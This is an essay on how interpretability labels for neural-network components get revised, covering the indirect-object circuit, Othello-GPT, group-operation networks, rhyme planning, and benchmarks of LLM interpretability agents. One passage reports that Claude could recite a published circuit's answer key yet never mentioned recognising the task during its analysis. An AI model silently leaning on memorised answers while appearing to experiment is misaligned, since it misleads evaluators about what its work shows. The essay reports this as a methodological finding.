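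Other labels from the original circuit are still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) introduces the task by describing the name movers and the "S-inhibition heads", which keep the name movers from attending to "John". But continued use doesn't confirm that the labels are correct, and researchers still disagree about a "previous-token" head.

### From "black or white" to "mine or theirs"

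In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of legal moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or showing it the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

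The team tested whether the network keeps track of the board by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict information from a network's activity. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, whereas the error rate of non-linear probes was as low as 1.7%. The team concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear form. They then adjusted the network's activity until the non-linear probe's output for a disc changed to the opposite colour, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

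In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda was suspicious of non-linear probes because he expected networks to store features as directions and knew that such a probe can do some of the computation itself. He found that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This pattern makes sense if the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player to move, rather than the disc's colour, because that player changes every move.

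| Player to move | A black disc is | A white disc is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | theirs |
| White | theirs | mine |

A direction for "mine" therefore corresponds to black discs on half of the moves and white discs on the other half, so a linear probe can't use it to find black discs. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board in the games Li's team used. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about

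53% + ½ · 47% ≈ 76%

of the time. That is close to what Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured for the old labels:

| Probe | Accuracy in the first layer | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, "black", "white" or "empty" | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, "black", "white" or "empty" | 63.4% | 98.7% |
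| Linear, "mine", "yours" or "empty" | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Another way to test the old and new labels is to train a linear probe on one player's turns and apply it to the other's. The probe should work unchanged if the network represents colours, but get the colours backwards if it represents ownership. Nanda reports that such a probe was nearly perfect on the turns it was trained on, and worked reasonably well on the others once he flipped its output.

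Interventions had not exposed the problem. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without an intervention, 0.12 after intervening with the non-linear probe, and 0.10 after adding the new "mine" direction. Both accounts imply that the legal moves will change when a disc does, so a researcher who relied on this experiment alone would have had no reason to revise the first account.

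Nanda found the evidence for the revision by studying the same network playing the same game. His prior expectation helped, because it made the published result look wrong to him and gave him something else to look for. Chris Olah had also predicted an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, thought the representation really was non-linear, but he then co-wrote the paper showing that it was linear.

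The first account was partly right. A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so the non-linear probe had found real information about the board. The new label also leaves some behaviour unexplained. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. That shouldn't happen if the network always works out the board first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few squares are empty, although changing the board representation still changes the predicted moves late in the game.

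*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports experiments on smaller networks trained on the same game. A linear probe could read the board from a network with a single layer, but interventions showed that the network wasn't using this information to choose its moves. A network with four layers did use it. A label such as "mine" can therefore correctly describe the information a direction contains but misdescribe its role in the circuit.

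### Three explanations of one calculation

The longest series of revisions concerns networks trained on group operations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used permutations of five objects as their main example. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing two rearrangements in a row always gives one of the 120. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to predict the combined permutation *ab*.

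Mathematicians can assign a matrix *M* to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Chughtai's team argued that the network stores such matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and gives each possible answer *c* the score

score of *c* = trace of *M*(*a*) · *M*(*b*) · *M*(*c*⁻¹)

Here *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, the three permutations cancel out and the trace is at its maximum. The team supported this account with evidence from the logits, the weights, the hidden neurons and ablations. For example, scores from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

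Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and at first noticed the same patterns. They changed their minds after plotting the input to a single neuron. The input took only a few distinct values and was almost identical for all the permutations in certain sets, called cosets. One such coset contains every permutation that puts object 5 in first place.

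On their account, a neuron adds one number that depends on *a* to another that depends on *b*. The two cancel when *ab* puts object 5 in first place, so a nonzero sum rules out that placement. The neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs several neurons for a reliable check. Twenty-five checks, one for each object in each place, are enough to identify any permutation without multiplying matrices. The team found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of matrices with a single entry.

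A small example shows why both accounts explain the logits. Suppose the right answer puts the objects in the order 2 1 3 4 5. For one of the two sets of matrices, the trace is always one less than the number of places where a candidate ordering matches the right answer. Each matching place is also a coset that the two orderings share.

| Candidate | Cosets in common with the right answer | Trace |
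|---|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 2 1 5 4 | 0 | −1 |

A network that counts common cosets will therefore produce logits that look like traces. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this and concluded that most of the original evidence fitted both accounts. They also tested their own account by intervention. Reversing the sign of one of a neuron's two numbers reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancelling. When they changed the neurons to output the absolute value of the sum, the network stayed accurate and became more confident in the right answers. They say the matrix account doesn't predict this.

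A year later, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found both accounts incomplete. The first treats the hidden layer's multiplication as a black box. The second includes the claim that a neuron's two numbers cancel when they should, but not that they stay well away from cancelling when they shouldn't. A network whose numbers came close to cancelling when they shouldn't would make mistakes.

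Wu's team noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each neuron gets its weights from a pair of them. This explains both earlier observations. The weights come from the matrices, as Chughtai's team had seen, and they are constant on cosets because many permutations send a given vector to the same place. It also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which the first paper had left as a puzzle. The more common set needs five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

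The team then tested the explanations in a new way, by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

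A poor explanation can't produce a falsely high guarantee, because the program checks how far the real network departs from it. A good one should give a high guarantee in less time than it takes to try every input. These are the averages for 100 networks:

| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
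| Coset explanation | 0% | |

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. About half of the networks got a guarantee near 100%, with 45% of them reaching at least 95%, and most of the others got 0%. When the team examined the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't work as the explanation said. In some, the neurons didn't cover every pair of vectors. The test had revealed a mistake in the team's explanation, which they had expected to apply more widely. They now claim to understand only about half of the networks.

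Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that couldn't have been using cosets as described, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them only weakly supported it. A high guarantee, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the program made overly cautious assumptions, and Wu's team wrote the program for the rival account themselves.

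These revisions needed no data from outside the task. All three teams could test every possible input, since there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400. Unlike Føllesdal's scientists, they had no more data about the network's behaviour to collect, and they made progress by looking at its neurons in a different way.

### "Planning" in rhymed verse

The most recent of the four labels, "planned word", has survived so far, but its meaning has become more precise. Lindsey and colleagues gave it in 2025 to the "rabbit" features that are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of a couplet's first line. The explanation built on this label is that the model first chooses a rhyme, then writes a line that leads to it.

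*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model writes one token at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of the future word is active early and influences the words that come before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise requires forward planning towards the rhyme and backward planning from the rhyme to the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that has settled on "rabbit" might write "He ran through the field like a startled", which would not lead naturally to "habit".

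*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that forward planning doesn't guarantee backward planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Amplifying the features for a different rhyme made the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switch to that rhyme, so these features influence the last word. The researchers then kept the words a model had written during the amplification, stopped amplifying the features and let the model finish the line. If those words had set up the new rhyme, the model should still have ended with it, but it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, but the result is still evidence against strong backward planning.

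The features were also less specific than "rabbit". For a rhyme such as "-ayed", the Qwen-3 models had one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. "Planned sound" would be a more accurate label for these features than "planned word".

Other studies give more support to the planning interpretation, partly because they measure something else. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and describes circuits similar to Haiku's. Its evidence comes from question answering as well as verse. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes trained on 1,000 couplets to look for information about the rhyme. In three large models, the probes worked much better at the end of the first line than at later positions in the couplet. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, there was no clear difference between these positions.

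The researchers sensibly call what they found "planning-compatible", because a probe can show that information about the rhyme is present without showing that the model uses it, as happened in the one-layer Othello network. The studies also reach different conclusions about how large a model has to be before it plans, and at least some of this disagreement is probably about what "planning" means. It can mean that a model has information about the rhyme, that this information affects the last word, or that it affects the whole line. A small model might meet only the first definition.

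All these results come from models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can't show that the original label was wrong. They show that a researcher shouldn't assume the label applies to another model just because the same kind of feature is active at the end of a line.

### Errors that nobody has reported

The first three cases rule out the strongest version of the sceptical view, on which a first label never gives way. They say very little about how often a wrong label survives. Readers learn of a mistake only if somebody checks the label again, the check is good enough to expose the mistake, and the result reaches print:

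published corrections = wrong labels × share rechecked × share of rechecks that lead to a published correction

Nobody knows any of the three quantities on the right. As an invented example, suppose two fields have each published 1,000 labels and four corrections.

| | Wrong labels | Share rechecked | Share of rechecks that lead to a correction | Corrections | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
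| Field A | 10 | 50% | 80% | 4 | 6 |
| Field B | 400 | 2% | 50% | 4 | 396 |

Someone who read only the corrections couldn't tell these fields apart.

The components in these cases were also unusually likely to be re-examined. Anybody can download GPT-2 small, Li's team published the weights of the Othello network, and the permutation networks are small enough to train again. The original papers were well known, so researchers could earn some credit by improving on them. Another team is much less likely to re-examine one feature among millions in a transcoder, labeled by a language model.

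The researchers involved may not be typical either. Neel Nanda co-wrote the first paper on permutations, the revision of the Othello labels and the paper on copy suppression. Conmy and Wattenberg both helped revise accounts they had originally worked on. Stander's team disputed one of Nanda's papers and thanked him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Labels may go unchallenged for longer when the researchers who proposed them are less open to criticism or have moved on to other work.

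The errors that researchers have caught were also fairly mild, and each first account was right enough for later researchers to build on. Head 10.7 does suppress names, the Othello network does track the board, and the permutation networks' weights do come from the matrices that Chughtai's team identified. A wrong label that gave researchers nothing to build on might be easier to notice, or it might mislead everyone, and we can't tell which from published corrections.

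A random sample of published labels would be more informative. Researchers could draw 100, have people who didn't write them test each against a plausible alternative label, and report every result, including those for labels that pass.

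## Whether more rounds of testing bring the interpretation closer to a known answer

Retesting published labels by hand is slow. A language-model agent can guess, test and revise much faster, and if researchers already know what the components do, they can score the result. The score shows whether revision leads to the right interpretation or only to one that has stopped changing.

### Scoring revisions without a known answer

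*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that revises the labels of single features. The agent starts with a label based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. In each round, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the feature's activity, and proposes a revised label. After four rounds, the researchers ranked the original and revised labels on seven measures, such as how well a language model can use the label to recognise activating passages.

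A revised label came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that revision consistently improves on the original. But each original label had four revised competitors, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. These are the shares for one layer:

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
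|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

With Claude and Gemini, every share is close to 20%, and the Claude figures come from only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than the label from any single round. Some revisions clearly helped. One feature's label changed from expressions of "knowledge and understanding" about technology to informal French phrasing, which the first label had missed. A direct comparison between the first and last labels would measure the value of extra rounds better than these win rates do.

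### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published circuits as the known answers. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 components. Two are for versions of the indirect-object task, and one completes acronyms. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, but was not told what each component does.

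The agent studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could check which tokens a head attends to or a component promotes, or patch in activity from another prompt. It stopped when it considered a hypothesis proved, after 4.5 rounds on average. For comparison, the agent's underlying model also received a fixed set of results from the same tools and described each component in one pass. A judge model, GPT-5, then matched every description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

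The two versions performed comparably, and neither consistently matched the human analyses. Haklay and colleagues' main explanation is that the score depends only on the final description, not on how the model reached it. The agent tried its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the one-pass version couldn't do. For example, it tested whether head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the "name movers", still picks out the other person when the prompt describes someone talking to them instead of giving them something.

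This is a real advantage, but better experiments should sometimes lead to better descriptions, which would score higher. But the score may have been too coarse to reflect many of these improvements. The judge chose among only two to seven published descriptions per circuit, so a description could become more precise without changing the match. For example, the agent concluded that head 9.9 works for human names but not for companies. Whether or not that is true, "name mover" is still the closest published description.

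### Answers the model already knew

Claude may also have memorized the answers beforehand. When the team asked about the indirect-object circuit, Claude listed the heads by number without running any experiments. Its lists of name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads matched the published ones exactly, and its list of duplicate-token heads contained all three published heads plus two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

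It would have been easy to miss that Claude recognised the task, because it never said so during the analysis, most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, and it made mistakes even though it could recite the answers when asked. For a different circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published work but still guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one from one example.

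To find out how much the experiments mattered, the team mixed noise into their results:

noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

On the indirect-object task, both versions did almost as well as before until α rose above 0.7, then got much worse. If Claude had only been reciting the published roles, even complete noise would have made no difference, so it must have used the evidence. The small effect of moderate noise could mean that Claude relied partly on memory, but it may also have found the pattern despite the noise. In one prompt, 0.87 of head 9.9's attention went to the right name. At α = 0.6, the name would keep about 0.35, and the shuffling would usually put about 0.52 on some other token. That other token would differ from prompt to prompt, so anyone comparing ten prompts could still find the pattern.

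The value of extra rounds is difficult to measure when the agent may remember the published answer. If its first guess is already that answer, further testing can't bring it any closer.

### When the published label is in doubt

More testing can also lead an agent away from a published label for good reason. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and labeled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

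The label has some basis, since a head with no preference would rarely attend to the previous token that often in any but a very short text. It could also be accurate on the original task, for which Tigges and colleagues used 70 examples. They chose tasks that others had analysed in other models because this gave them "clues as to how our models likely perform these tasks". Their expectations therefore came partly from earlier circuits, though they also intervened on their models to check that the same types of component appeared. "Attends to the previous token in some contexts" would be a safer label, but an agent that gave it might lose points for disagreeing with the answer key.

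The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published description assigns 40 heads to a group of "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the queried box. When Haklay's team tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the right object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2%.

The team therefore proposed a measure that needs no published labels. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies from there. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. The team exchanged each set separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed, and used the average as the distance between the two heads. Each head then gets a score for how well it fits its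 group:

score = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

Here *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the head clearly belongs where it is, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
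|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better than the one-pass version on two circuits and worse on three, mostly by less than the scores varied between runs. Errors in the published labels can't explain this tie, because the measure doesn't use those labels. The published human groupings scored at least as well as both versions on every circuit, even in the box-tracking task, which is some evidence for them despite the doubtful heads.

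However, the measure tests groups and not labels, so the name movers would get the same score if somebody called them "punctuation heads". Two heads that do nothing on a task might also look interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can avoid both remembered and doubtful answers by building the circuit themselves. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, describe how to make such a network:

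1. Write a program for a simple task in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. Use a tool called Tracr to turn the program into a transformer. Every step of the program now has a known place in the network, but most of the weights are zero, which is very unlike a trained network.
3. Train a second transformer to imitate the first. Match some of its components to those of the first, replace the activity of matching components in both networks with their activity on another input, and adjust the second network until the outputs agree.
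4. During the same training, replace the activity of components that have no match, and penalise any change in the output. Otherwise these components could do part of the work unnoticed.

The team trained its 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of replacement test every time on a separate set of inputs. These networks' weights resemble those of ordinary networks much more closely than Tracr's do. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs, 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and had to be left out.

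One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "c x a", the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took 84 of these networks and used the programs to write a reference description for each of their 163 components. They left out the indirect-object networks because an agent might remember that circuit. Their agent receives a list of the components and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task.

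For each component, the agent first observes its activity without changing anything. It then proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three. After testing all the components, it writes a sentence about each one and describes the task as a whole.

The cycle worked well on the fraction network. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw that the MLP layer's output for "x" differed greatly from its outputs for other tokens, which barely differed from one another. It correctly guessed that the layer detects "x". When it then replaced the layer's activity on an "x" with its activity on a "c", the network's output shifted almost completely to what it would be for a "c".

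### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

Over all 84 networks, the agent described the task better than it described the components. These are the results for the three strongest models:

| Model | Tasks described correctly | Score for component descriptions | Components fully correct (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 0–46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 16–58% |
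| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 18–59% |

The two scores are on different scales. A task description is either right or wrong, whereas a component description scores 0 if it is wrong, ½ if it is partly right and 1 if it is right. (Two judge models scored each description, and the lower score counted.) Gemini's 0.59 could therefore mean that 59% of its component descriptions were right and the rest wrong. It could also mean that 18% were right and 82% partly right, since 0.18 + ½ · 0.82 = 0.59. The last column of the table gives this range for each model.

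With every model, the agent did at least 17 percentage points worse on components than on tasks if only fully correct descriptions count, but the gap could disappear if partly correct ones count too. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent often got details of the mechanism wrong, but not that it usually misunderstood the components altogether.

According to one description of the fraction network, the attention head attends more to "x" than to other tokens. This is partly right under the judges' rubric, because the head does calculate a running fraction, but the program gives every token the same weight. After "c x a", equal weights give (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. If "x" had twice the weight of the others, the average would be (0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1/2, which is wrong unless something later corrects it.

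An agent can make this mistake and still describe the task perfectly, because the example "c x a" and its output nearly reveal the task. Khan and colleagues' instructions make this more likely by telling the agent to infer the task from both the examples and the components, and to prioritize the examples if the two conflict. The team also gave the same information to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It described the tasks as accurately as the team's agent did, at 77%.

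The examples don't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet's task score fell from 75% to 57% when the team removed the observation stage. But a correct account of the whole is weak evidence for the labels if someone could reach it without them.

A conflict between the components and the examples would also be a reason to re-examine the components, as a reader rereads a sentence that doesn't fit the story. Khan's agent describes the task last and never goes back to the components. Haklay's agent likewise studies each component separately, then groups them without running further experiments. Both studies therefore test whether repeated experiments improve a label, but neither uses the finished explanation of the circuit to revise its labels.

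### Where the cycle failed

The agent's first hypotheses were usually well grounded in its observations. One of the researchers checked 17 components and found that, with each of the three strongest models, the hypothesis followed fully from the observations for 16 of them. Such a hypothesis can still be wrong, so the agent needs to test it.

The testing stage had more problems. Two people rated the agent's test plans, and the team counted how often its code ran without an error. The team also ran the agent without this stage, so that it kept its first hypothesis.

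| Model | Quality of test plans (out of 2) | Code that ran | Tasks correct, with and without testing | Component score, with and without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63%, 60% | 0.46, 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75%, 65% | 0.58, 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83%, 69% | 0.59, 0.53 |

Testing helped all three models, which is the most direct evidence here that the cycle can bring an interpretation closer to a known answer. However, component scores rose only slightly, and GPT-5.4's barely rose at all. Its test plans were rated the best, but nearly half of its code failed. Its three-point gain on tasks is also no larger than the variation between repeated runs on a subset of the networks. The plan ratings are less reliable than the other figures because the two raters often disagreed.

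A typical weakness was that a test couldn't distinguish the hypothesis from similar ones. For the attention head in the fraction network, one plan was to replace the head's activity with its average and see whether the output changed. A change would show that the network needs the head, but not whether the head gives all tokens equal weight or favours "x", because the output would change in either case. An agent could repeat such a test for many rounds without discovering its mistake.

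Models that left fewer components without a supported hypothesis after three attempts also tended to give better final explanations. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that completing the cycle matters. But a more capable model may be better at both finding supported hypotheses and writing final explanations, so the pattern doesn't show that a fourth or fifth attempt would have improved any model's explanations.

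### What small networks leave untested

The constructed circuits are much simpler than those in language models. They have fewer than two components on average, and the agent is told which ones they are. Each network performs a single task and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, has too few features to show superposition. An agent that does well on these circuits hasn't shown that it can label a feature that responds to several unrelated things, or interpret a graph with hundreds of nodes.

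Even with a known answer, how a component works is less certain than what it contributes. The training compares the outputs of the two networks when components exchange their activity, but it doesn't specify where a head attends. A trained head could in principle reach the right result differently from the program, which is a small version of the identifiability problem.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave Claude a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. For one attention head, a failed test led to a better label. Claude first guessed that the head was the main route for the third number, but removing it had no effect on the model's accuracy. Claude then guessed that the head was a backup. After it removed two other heads that carry the same number, removing this one as well caused a large drop in accuracy. Claude could correct the label because it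 considered what the rest of the circuit was doing.

Three people rated the descriptions of the ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best scores on the constructed networks and by far the worst on this circuit. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards the answer, although removing some of these components made little or no difference. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they do show that success on small constructed networks may not carry over to a language model. The reference descriptions for this circuit also came from the team's own experiments, so they could contain the kind of mistakes that Haklay and colleagues found in published labels.
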